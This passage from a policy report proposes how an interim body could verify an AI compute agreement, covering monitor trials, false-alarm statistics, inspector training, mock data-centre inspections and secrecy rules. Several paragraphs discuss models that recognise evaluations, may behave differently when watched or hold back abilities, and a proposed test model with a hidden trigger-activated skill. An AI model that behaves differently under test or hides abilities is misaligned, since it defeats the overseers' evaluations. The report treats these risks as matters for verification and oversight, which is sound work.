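The proposed programme has five stages, and a monitor would have to pass each one before starting the next. The pass marks are suggestions. A site-day is one day of monitoring at one site.

| Stage | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Staff run permitted and prohibited work on the body's own chips; outside experts try to disguise training | Catches 95% of training under every disguise, including ones the designers had not seen |
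| Volunteer data centre | The monitor watches ordinary commercial work | Data for 95% of hours; no harm to the operator's service; no false alarm in 300 site-days |
| Blind trial | A separate team plants violations on dates the analysts do not know | All of 59 violations caught, or 92 of 93 |
| Certification | Independent engineers check the device, its seals, its data link and its response to known training | Meets every item in the specification |
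| Provisional operation | Members receive data regularly, with surprise tests each year | Data for 95% of hours; every gap explained; no false alarm in 3,000 site-days before expanding beyond 20 sites |

Parts of the first stage are already under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the hardware company is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but letting attackers control the test plan is a good model for an interim body.

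The blind trial uses 59 violations because a monitor that catches only 95 percent of violations has about a 5 percent chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Passing is therefore good evidence that the monitor's true rate is higher than 95 percent. But even a monitor that catches 99 percent would miss at least one of the 59 almost half the time, so the table also offers a longer trial that allows one miss. Members should choose between the two trials before testing starts, because otherwise staff might keep adding violations until the monitor passes.

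Planted violations could also take up more than half of the $6 million set aside for test sites. If each one used 1,000 chips for a day at the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $60,000, and 59 would cost about $3.5 million. Shorter violations would be cheaper but would give the monitor less time to detect a disguised run. An operator could reduce the cost by lending chips at quiet times, as long as its staff did not tell the analysts about the tests.

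Proving a low false-alarm rate takes even longer. If a monitor raises no false alarms in a given number of site-days, the true rate is probably below three divided by that number. Two test sites would need five months to collect 300 site-days, which would support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent per site-day. Supporting a claim of 0.1 percent would take 3,000 site-days, which two sites would need more than four years to collect but twenty could collect in five months. A programme with only a few sites can therefore show that a monitor detects cheating long before it can show that the monitor rarely raises false alarms.

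### False alarms across 200 sites

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres, each with a power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated. Each meter would make 288 five-minute recordings a day. If 1 percent of recordings of permitted activity set off an alarm, each site would produce about three false alarms a day, and all 200 would produce 576. A staff of 100 could not investigate that many, and operators would soon stop answering questions.

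The day-long test avoids this by combining weak evidence from many recordings. It gives each recording a score of 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the share of innocent recordings that look at least as much like training. If one innocent recording in 100 does, p is 0.01 and the score is 5. The test multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Four such recordings in a row give a product of 625, and a fifth raises it to 3,125, which triggers the alarm. A typical innocent recording scores about 0.7, which lowers the product.

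This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1 percent however long the test runs. But months of innocent work would push the product so low that the monitor might take a very long time to notice a training run that began later, so staff would have to restart the test regularly. If they restarted it daily, 200 sites would produce 200 × 365 × 0.001, or 73 false alarms a year. The simulation produced three false alarms in 2,000 days of innocent work, which is consistent with about 35 to 320 a year across the 200 sites.

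With 73 false alarms a year, the 96-hour clarification procedure proposed earlier would usually have about one case open at a time, and an honest site would be questioned roughly once every three years. But if two sites hid training in a year and the monitor caught both, only two of the 75 alarms would be real, so governments that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would be wrong 97 percent of the time.

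Recomputation could screen the alarms before anyone asked the operator for an explanation. If it wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the false ones, fewer than four a year would remain. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true. For example, a company that processes large batches of queries every night could trigger the power meter each time, and incomplete records of that work could then fail recomputation. Permitted small-scale training would also set off the meter. Staff would need a list of known causes of false alarms for each site, based on the months of ordinary work in the second stage.

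Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cheating. At the simulated threshold, the meter already missed the strongest disguise in 13 percent of day-long runs, and in most of those cases longer monitoring would not have helped. Members should set the threshold themselves, because it determines how often honest companies face questions and how much hidden training goes unnoticed.

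### Monitoring that depends on the host

Unlike seismic stations, most compute monitors work only where the operator allows them on site and leaves them running. Without such access, records of chip sales can suggest that a large site exists, but not what it is computing.

Gaps in coverage therefore matter more for compute monitoring than for the test-ban network. About 9 percent of that network's stations still lacked certification in mid-2025, but the rest could cover much of the same ground. If 9 percent of 10 million AI chips had no monitor, the monitors on the other chips would provide no information about them. Working together at the speed used in the earlier examples, those 900,000 chips could reach the cap in about 32 days. Chip registries are valuable because members can at least use them to see how many chips are missing from the system.

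Some people doubt that states need new monitoring technology. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that the United States and China could place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies now, with broad physical access and permission to read code, work records and internal messages. Scher and Thiergart agree that greater access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspections would be the quickest way to verify an urgent agreement, but they would expose far more company secrets than a power meter does. A government that will not yet accept inspectors might still accept a meter, and the trials would show how much inspection the meter can replace.

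An operator with something to hide might also switch off a monitor and blame a technical fault, so the body should report any unexplained loss of data to members as quickly as it reports a suspicious signal. The monitoring programme would be failing if the number of certified sites rose every year but none was in a country that other members had reason to suspect.

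## Training inspectors and building evaluation capacity

When a monitor raises an alarm, inspectors may have to visit the site to find the cause, and evaluators may have to test the model that was running there. An interim body would need to train both groups without knowing when or whether an agreement would take effect. The OPCW commission faced the same uncertainty, and its inspectors were not ready until about a month after its treaty took effect.

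### A course with no start date

The commission prepared what it could before it took on any trainees. In April 1994 it adopted rules for certifying courses offered by member states, and OPCW's *Guidelines for the Certification of Training Courses Offered by Member States* (1997) later carried those rules over to the permanent organization. OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* shows that an expert group was discussing a letter of appointment for trainees by June 1995. The group approved the letter and a secrecy agreement in January 1996, and the next month discussed borrowing training facilities from member states.

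Deciding when to start the course was harder, because nobody knew when the Convention would take effect. The commission's planners thought the 65th ratification might come in July 1994. If the commission had hired trainees then, the trainees would have waited almost three years for their first inspection. According to the OPCW, Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which left the commission 180 days before the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The course began in early January 1997 and ended about 21 weeks later, on 31 May. To finish by 29 April, it would have had to start in early December.

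The Convention's timetable made up for the delay, since inspectors had little to inspect until states had made their declarations. The course had three modules, covering common basics, then specialist skills, then practice inspections. According to OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B1* (1997), 32 of the 146 trainees left after the second module to prepare for inspections in the United States in late June, and the other 114 carried on.

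On its first day, the OPCW had a working laboratory, a store of equipment and a class of nearly trained inspectors. It did not yet have a permanent headquarters. The Preparatory Commission expected the building to be finished in January 1998.

The commission could train citizens of any signatory, but the permanent organization could employ only citizens of states that had ratified. Of the 146 trainees, 25 came from states that had not ratified. According to OPCW (1998), the first course eventually supplied 122 inspectors and 4 assistants, against a planned force of 211. For a second course in 1998, the organization chose 79 people from up to 1,500 applicants.

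An AI agreement could leave less time for training. MIRI's draft treaty gives states 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities, which is too short for a 21-week course. An interim body could teach the first two modules in advance to people who keep their existing jobs, and leave only the practice inspections until a start date is known. If the agreement had a similar nationality rule and the same share of trainees came from states outside it, the body would need to train about 120 people to end up with 100 it could employ.

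### Trial inspections during the negotiations

Many governments ran national trial inspections during the negotiations, well before the OPCW commission existed. Their own officials inspected a chemical plant or another site at home under the draft rules. The Conference on Disarmament's documents for 1990 include a trial report from Yugoslavia and one from West Germany on its second trial, a practice challenge inspection.

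Governments learned from the trials what hosting an inspection would be like and where the draft needed work, especially on commercial and military secrets. Britain's trials had the clearest effect. After six practice challenge inspections at very sensitive sites, Britain proposed managed access in 1990, a set of rules that let a host shield secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Some governments remained unconvinced, and in 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed more protection for the inspected site. Their version became the basis of the final text.

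States could run trials like these for AI without founding a new organization. A government could ask one operator to host its officials for a week while they apply a draft rule, such as a chip count, and then publish what went wrong. Officials may not inspect a friendly domestic company closely, so a second round should include inspectors from another country. But even the first round would be useful, given how many governments submitted their chemical declarations late in 1997.

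### Surrogate inspectors and field exercises

The CTBTO commission trains "surrogate inspectors" for inspections that no state can yet request. Most are experts nominated by governments, and the rest work for the secretariat. At the end of 2025, the commission had 140 people on its roster and another 96 in training, from 74 countries. The treaty generally limits a field team to 40 people, so the roster could fill several teams.

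Roster members have to keep their skills up to date. In late 2025 the secretariat marked everyone on the roster as "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed tests. Without a check like this, member states would not know how many roster members could still do the job.

The inspection manual is still a draft. The secretariat froze one version for its latest exercise so that trainees could learn a single text while delegates continued to edit the manual. The secretariat's working instructions have developed separately, and experts did not compare them systematically with the draft until November 2025. An AI body should expect its engineers' practices to diverge in the same way from the rules diplomats are negotiating.

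The equipment also has gaps. CTBTO lists drilling, active seismic surveys and the measurement of argon-37 among the capabilities that need work. Argon-37 is valuable evidence because it is a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion creates in the surrounding rock. A new system for measuring it was still being designed at the end of 2025.

The commission tests the people, manual and equipment together in large field exercises. The first took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where inspectors investigated a suspected explosion in an invented country. The secretariat used this exercise to answer Iran's claim that seismic analysis would take at least ten days. The second ran for five weeks in Jordan in late 2014, again with an invented country under suspicion. Inspectors searched almost 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea and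 used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows.

The third exercise was to take place in Sri Lanka in 2025, after several smaller ones. One of these, in Hungary in 2024, produced lessons about inspection techniques, logistics, communications, safety and exercise design. Sri Lanka withdrew in February 2025. The commission turned to Namibia, which had offered in 2022 to host, but the exercise was still delayed by about a year.

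According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the exercise was due to run from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for sites the organizers had planted. The N$150 million cost is roughly US$9 million, more than four times the interim body's annual budget for training and travel.

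Exercises like these show that a trained team can work together in difficult terrain and find what the organizers have hidden. They are much weaker evidence of how the team would perform in a real inspection, in which the host might delay visas, dispute every route and destroy evidence. A gap like the twelve years between the second and third exercises would be far too long for AI. An AI verification body could afford small exercises every few months, and it should have a second data centre ready in case the first host withdraws.

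### What a model test can establish

A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability may still have the ability. The evaluators may have prompted the model poorly, allowed too little time, or left out a tool that a determined user would have. They also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses, since later training can add abilities.

Even a well-run test leaves statistical uncertainty. If a model fails a task in all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3 percent, but it could still be 1 percent. At that rate, someone who could make 1,000 attempts and recognize a correct answer would almost certainly succeed. Evaluators should therefore report the number of attempts and the help they gave the model, as well as whether it passed.

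The network of AI safety institutes has been working on such problems through joint tests. In November 2024, several institutes tried out the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members gave two openly available models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human reviewers. Members ran another exercise, on models that carry out tasks by themselves, mainly to find problems with the test methods. This work is useful, but the institutes have not yet produced anything like the standard procedures chemists use to identify sarin.

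A more recent difficulty is that models can recognize when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. But a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

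This matters most for rules about what a model tends to do. For rules about what it can do, evaluators can train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was holding back, but they would need much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. For now, an agreement should rely more on limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips and training runs, than on a promise that a model is well behaved.

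An interim body could also test the evaluators. In June 1993 the OPCW commission's chemists recommended regular proficiency tests for laboratories, in which each would analyse samples whose contents the organizers knew. For AI, engineers could train a small model to hide a harmless skill unless the prompt contained a certain phrase, and several teams could then examine the model without knowing what the skill was. If only two teams in ten found it, members would know that a real evaluation that found nothing was weak evidence that a model had no hidden skills.

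### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some evaluators already work inside the companies they assess. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

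In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why this access is valuable. In October 2026 METR reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded from that version.

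Redactions can still remove the most important part of a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence.

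These arrangements are the best working model for AI inspectors, although they are only weeks old and depend on the companies' consent. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. An interim body could keep the employee-like access and the right to publish, but choose the evaluators itself. Every report should state how much the company removed and why, and a small group from several countries should be able to read the removed parts and say whether they change the conclusion.

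### A mock inspection of a data centre

The proposed exercise uses the 100,000-chip site from the earlier examples, which has 12,500 servers with eight chips each. The operator has declared that the site only answers users' queries. A control team, which runs the exercise and keeps its plans from the inspectors, secretly trains a model on 125 servers, or 1 percent of the total, for 48 hours before the inspectors give notice. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the training costs $120,000. The control team also connects an undeclared network cable and runs a large batch of ordinary queries that looks like training.

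| Time | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | With the host's invitation in hand, the body gives 48 hours' notice; the operator sends a digital fingerprint of its logs | Whether inspectors would notice if someone changed the logs later |
| Hour 48 | Twelve inspectors arrive and compare the building and its cables with the plans | Whether they find the extra cable |
| Day 1 | They count the servers; both sides draw a random sample | Whether the count matches the register |
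| Days 2–4 | Four pairs check 300 sampled entries and re-run some of the work | Whether they find the hidden training |
| Day 5 | Inspectors interview engineers and discuss the facts with the host | Whether they can explain the batch of queries |
| Day 8 | The report goes to all members | Whether it keeps to measurements and protects customers' secrets |
| Day 9 | The control team reveals what it planted | How much the inspectors missed or misread |

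The notice period is the hardest part to get right. In a chemical challenge inspection, the host has 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to start recording vehicles that leave the site. At a data centre, the operator could send the evidence off site by cable in much less time, or stop the training. The inspectors therefore examine records from the 48 hours before notice, and use the fingerprint to detect any later changes to them. The fingerprint cannot reveal a log that was false from the beginning, so the inspectors also re-run some of the work.

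To draw the sample, the inspectors and the operator each write down a long random number and seal it. They open the two together, add them up and feed the total into a program that both sides have examined, which picks the entries. Neither side can steer the choice, because each must seal its own number before seeing the other's.

The inspectors would fail the exercise if they failed to detect the training run or if they accused the operator because of the innocent queries. If a team passes every exercise, the control team is probably making the task too easy.

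### How many checks are enough

Each entry in the sample covers one server for one hour, so the 48 hours contain 600,000 entries, of which 6,000 are false. A random check has a 99 percent chance of picking an accurate entry. The chance that all 300 checks pick accurate entries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 95 percent. A site with ten times as many servers would need about the same number of checks, as long as 1 percent of its entries were false.

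At 20 minutes each, 300 checks would take 100 hours, or about 25 hours for each of the four pairs. This fits into three long days, but it assumes that the pairs recognize every false entry they check. The table shows what happens if they miss some.

| Chance that a check recognizes a false entry | Chance of finding at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
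| 80% | 91% | 373 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |

If a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest entries, 300 checks would produce on average about three false flags and three real ones. Inspectors would therefore need a second, independent test before reporting any flagged entry.

A tired team might also check all eight chips in a server and count them as eight separate checks. If the operator misuses whole servers, those eight results give no more information than one. Checking 300 chips this way would cover only 38 servers, and the chance of finding the misuse would fall from 95 percent to about 32 percent.

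If the inspectors find nothing, they can report that misuse was probably below 1 percent in the period they examined, but not that there was none. Whether 1 percent is a sensible target depends on the rule. At this site, 1 percent of the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, just over a hundredth of the illustrative cap of 10²⁷. The site would have to misuse about four fifths of its capacity to reach the cap within a year. Two reliable random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching misuse on that scale.

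The 1 percent target makes more sense if a government could spread a training run over many sites. Eighty sites like this one, each diverting 1 percent of its chips, could together reach the cap in a year if they had fast enough links. Four random checks at each site, 320 in total, would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, so inspectors would not need 300 checks at every site. The travel would probably cost more than the checks, though.

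## Protecting company and state secrets

Inspectors who sample an operator's logs may learn how a company trains its models or which customers rent its chips. If those secrets leak, operators will stop volunteering sites and governments will suspect that the inspections were espionage. But an operator can also hide a violation by calling the evidence a trade secret or a matter of national security. Rules written only to stop leaks would make this easier, so an interim body needs to decide at the same time what it will keep secret and what every member must receive.

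### How the chemical weapons regime handles secrets

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention enter private plants, and the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what they can take away. They may request only the information their task requires and may not record irrelevant things they happen to see. Plans and photographs needed only for one site can stay locked up there. As far as possible, the OPCW secretariat stores its files in a form that does not identify the plant.

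Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The organization notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state.

The classification system in OPCW (2017) has three levels, based on how much harm a leak could do. Information is "Restricted" if a leak could harm a state's or company's interests, "Protected" if it could do substantial damage and "Highly Protected" if it could do serious damage. Inspection reports are usually Protected, while customer lists and diagrams of a plant's processes are usually Highly Protected. The state that supplies the information chooses the level, which lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date.

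A document's level determines how people must handle it, but not who may see it. Employees see only what their work requires, which is called need-to-know access. But every state party is entitled to the other states' declarations and to general reports on the results of verification, whatever level those documents have. The policy also forbids states from using confidentiality to hide non-compliance.

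Managed access applies the same compromise during a visit. The host can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. In a challenge inspection, the host can also cover equipment, log off computers or have inspectors choose a sample of buildings rather than enter them all. But the host must still demonstrate compliance, so if it refuses some access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

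This would work well at a data centre with a military customer. Suppose the customer uses a closed hall with 10,000 chips, which would need almost eight years to reach the illustrative cap. Inspectors could leave the hall closed if they could confirm the number of chips and that no fast cables connected the hall to others. Inspectors would need much stronger evidence if the hall had 80,000 chips, which could reach the cap in about a year.

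When someone alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general investigates and can discipline staff. In serious cases, the director-general can also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. A commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions, considers disputes between a state and the organization. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, issues a report that does not bind either side. The treaty exempts the organization from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company could receive no compensation even if the person responsible is dismissed.

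### What the OPCW commission settled in advance

Most of these rules existed before the Convention took effect. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality, Eighth Report* (1995) presented a combined draft of the policy that June. The commission adopted the policy the next month and began applying it to its own work, 21 months before the Convention was in force.

The experts had not settled how national courts would try staff members who lost their immunity, how states would deal with other people and companies that leaked secrets, or who would compensate the victims. Nobody had made a further proposal on compensation, and the group sent that question back to the secretariat and national capitals for more study. It did note the importance of "credible and reliable sanctions".

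The OPCW commission could draft its rules at this pace because inspections had not begun and it held few industrial secrets. An AI body would receive operators' data in its first pilot, so it would need at least a short version of such rules before the pilot starts.

### Open data for governments, limited data for scientists

The CTBTO commission, by contrast, makes its monitoring data available to every signatory. Members adopted CTBTO's *Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) in the commission's second year. Each government nominates its own users through official channels. An older CTBTO notice limited each state to 28 users, which would allow more than 5,000 across the 187 signatories.

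Scientists get much less access. CTBTO's *vDec* page for research access offers free data to organizations with an approved project and a signed contract. At most three people per contract may request data, and they may not pass it on or publish it in raw form. Under CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), they must send the secretariat a copy of any publication in advance. If the secretariat does not object within five working days, they can publish.

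Wide access among governments makes it hard for one state to control what the others learn. Such access suits seismic recordings, which reveal few commercial secrets, but it would be reckless for an AI company's logs. An AI body could send chip counts to all members, following the test-ban model, and protect almost everything else, following the chemical model. The five-day rule would be worth copying for academics who study the monitors, because they might find faults the staff missed.

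### When Russian stations stopped transmitting

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that Russian stations that detect radioactive particles and gases began to stop sending data to Vienna two days later. By 13 August only two of the seven were still sending data, and by 20 August two more had resumed. Bilibino, in far eastern Siberia, was one of the stations that stopped, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

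Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". *Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019) cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. The timing makes a deliberate shutdown more likely, although a single network fault could have affected them all. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile, and the radioactive traces could have helped outsiders work out its design.

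Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. The head of the CTBTO had posted a simulation of the possible plume on social media, and Russia accused the organization of meddling by sharing information with the public. The complaint about the mandate had some merit, since nobody was alleging a nuclear test. But the same stations would have helped to detect a test, so while they sent no data, other governments lost information they were supposed to have.

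If this was a shutdown by Russia, it also hid very little. Russia's own weather service later listed four radioactive substances detected in a nearby city, which confirmed that the accident had involved nuclear fission.

An AI operator could face the same temptation if a monitor threatened to expose a secret unrelated to the agreement, such as work for an intelligence agency. A pilot agreement could let the operator declare a pause in monitoring, with notice, for up to perhaps 20 days a year, so that an operator with an honest reason would not have to invent a fault. The body would count every chip-hour during the pause as unverified. Ten days at the 100,000-chip site would add about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the unexplained total, or 3.5 percent of the cap. Members could tolerate that more easily than an unexplained fault.

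### UNSCOM and national intelligence

A government used inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to collect intelligence. The Security Council created the commission in 1991 to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments.

In early 1999 the United States confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraqi security services. Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes reports that Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders only the information relevant to disarmament, and that the intercepted information helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that the inspectors had helped with spying.

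A more damaging report followed in March. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The newspaper's sources said UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and Butler, his predecessor and the UN Secretary-General all denied knowledge of the operation. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM.

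These reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back to Iraq, though they did not end its inspections. Iraq had already banned those in August 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left before the December air strikes. Its inspectors never returned. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). The UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284* made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government.

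The new commission's independence limited its exchange of intelligence with governments. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it a weaker body that at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Arms Control Association in *Anticipating Inspections* that he did not want intelligence data until the commission had its own intelligence expert. The Institute for Science and International Security supported Blix's efforts to keep inspectors impartial but argued that a ban on two-way exchange would harm their work. Inspectors who found suspicious equipment had routinely asked the country that supplied it for more information.

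An AI body could accept tips from any government but give that government only the information all members receive. If inspectors found an unregistered chip, they could ask its manufacturer about the serial number without naming the site. This would preserve most of the benefit the institute describes, though governments might share less if they got no extra information in return.

To guard against tampering like the hidden antennas, the body could also bring four identical monitors to a site and let the host choose one to install and take the other three apart. If a supplier had altered only one of the four, the host would have a three in four chance of opening it. If the supplier had altered all four, the host would be certain to open an altered monitor but might still miss a very well-hidden change.

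### Sorting AI information by sensitivity

The table lists proposed confidentiality levels for an AI body, using the OPCW's names. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Information | Level | Who needs it | Where they may examine it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Restricted | All members | The body's office and national capitals | While the chips are in use |
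| Power data | Protected | Monitoring analysts; members, after an unexplained alarm | The body's secure network | Detailed readings for two years, then daily totals |
| Workload logs | Highly Protected | Inspectors assigned to the site | At the site | Two years with the operator; the body keeps only fingerprints |
| Training methods | Highly Protected | Approved software; an inspector only if the software finds a mismatch | At the site, on machines with no outside connection | Until the check ends |
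| Evaluation results | Protected; Highly Protected if they contain dangerous instructions | Members get the result and number of attempts; evaluators see the model's answers | Answers at the site; summaries anywhere members meet | Summaries while the model is in use; answers for one year |
| Model weights | Highly Protected | Test software only | At the site | The body never holds a copy |

The two-year retention period for logs and power data is based on how long a site would take to reach the cap. The 100,000-chip site would need about 290 days, so an operator that deleted its logs after 90 days could hide most of a prohibited run. A site with 40,000 chips would need almost two years, and smaller sites would have to keep their records longer.

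Evaluation results are the hardest information to classify as secret or shareable. A government needs to know that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but the answers that demonstrate this ability could also serve as instructions. A company might also want to hide a bad result from its customers. Members should therefore always receive the result, even if nobody outside the site sees the answers.

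Operators will tend to choose the highest classification level for everything. An AI body could discourage this by making every classification above Restricted expire after two years unless the operator gives a reason to renew it. OPCW classifications last indefinitely by default. The AI body should also list the facts that members receive regardless of classification, including chip counts, gaps in the data and unexplained alarms. If almost every record is still Highly Protected after the first year, the system probably no longer separates real secrets from embarrassing facts.

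### Checking data without seeing it

**On-premises review.** Inspectors read records on the operator's machines in a room at the site and take away only an agreed form. This needs no new technology, but people remember what they read, and an engineer among them may learn a valuable training method from one page. The operator could also show inspectors records that were false from the start, and digital fingerprints would not reveal this.

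A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. The operator supplies its data, the verifier supplies its test, and neither sees what the other put in. Some commercial AI chips already have enclaves, but Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government. They also discuss fitting a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Both sides would still have to trust whoever made the hardware, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems.

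A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a statement about its records is true without revealing the records. The operator first hands over a digital fingerprint of the records, then computes a proof that the records with that fingerprint add up to fewer than, say, 10²⁷ operations. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the records. Producing a proof usually takes many times more computing than the work it covers, so proving every step of a large training run is still impractical. The proof also cannot show that the records are complete. If the operator left out 20,000 chips, the proof would pass even if the true total were over the limit, so someone would still have to count the chips.

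Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in those who run it. Their proposed safeguards include limiting checks to large-scale computing and thoroughly vetting the monitoring devices. They also recommend narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes. An AI verification body's secrecy rules should allow an operator's employees to report suspected violations to the body, because confidentiality contracts could otherwise hide violations that instruments miss.

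### A training run below the cap

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site declares that it carried out one large training run last year, using 60,000 chips for 290 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run took about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 60 percent of the cap. The operator says the site spent the rest of its computing time answering queries.

A direct check of the computation used in training would reveal the model's design. For a common type of language model, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or small piece of text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 200 trillion tokens would need 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could easily do this calculation, but they would need the number of weights and the number of tokens, both of which rivals would want to know.

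The body could confirm the total without learning either:

1. During the year, the operator hands over fingerprints of its logs and of copies of the model that it saves at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors count the chips. A site with 100,000 has 876 million chip-hours a year, and the declared run used about 418 million of them.
3. Inspectors and the operator jointly draw a random sample of the training run and of the other work.
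4. The operator loads the sampled records into a small computing room at the site that both sides guard. Approved software checks them against the fingerprints, re-runs the work and counts the operations.
5. The software reports only whether the results matched, whether the chips ran below an agreed speed and whether the total was below the cap. Both sides watch as staff erase the machines.

The number of checks needed depends on how fast the chips ran. At 40 percent of rated speed, a run at the cap takes about 694 million chip-hours. The operator would have to disguise 277 million chip-hours of training as queries, which is 60 percent of the site's other work. Four reliable random checks of that other work would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

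At 60 percent of rated speed, the declared run alone would total 9 × 10²⁶ operations. The operator could then exceed the cap by disguising only 10 percent of the other work, and inspectors would need 29 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry. Above about 66 percent, the declared run would exceed the cap by itself. The speed is therefore the most important thing for the re-run to establish. A company may consider this speed a secret because it shows how well its engineers use their chips, so the software would report only that the speed was below 60 percent.

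Inspectors must also check whether the training started from an existing model. If that model was trained at another site, the operations used to train it should count towards the total. Re-running the first stretch of training would show whether the model started from random numbers, as a new one normally does.

Members would receive the answers and the chip count, but no weights, training text or code. The guarded room is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and a government might refuse to put its most advanced company's records in such a facility, even on its own territory.

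### When nobody can punish a leak

Even without a treaty, an interim body could use many of the measures a treaty body uses against leaks, which partly answers companies' reasonable concern about opening their logs to it. The OPCW, a treaty body, can dismiss staff who leak secrets, withhold some of their financial entitlements, bar them from future jobs and waive their immunity. An interim body could write all of these measures into its staff rules and contracts. It could also require each government, when it joins, to protect the data it receives and to help investigate leaks.

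An AI verification body cannot by itself make it a crime to sell an operator's secrets. Before the first pilot, the host state and the home states of the staff should confirm that their courts could try someone who did so. The OPCW commission had not settled this question two years into its work, so an AI body should raise it early. It should not give staff from countries without such a law access to Highly Protected records.

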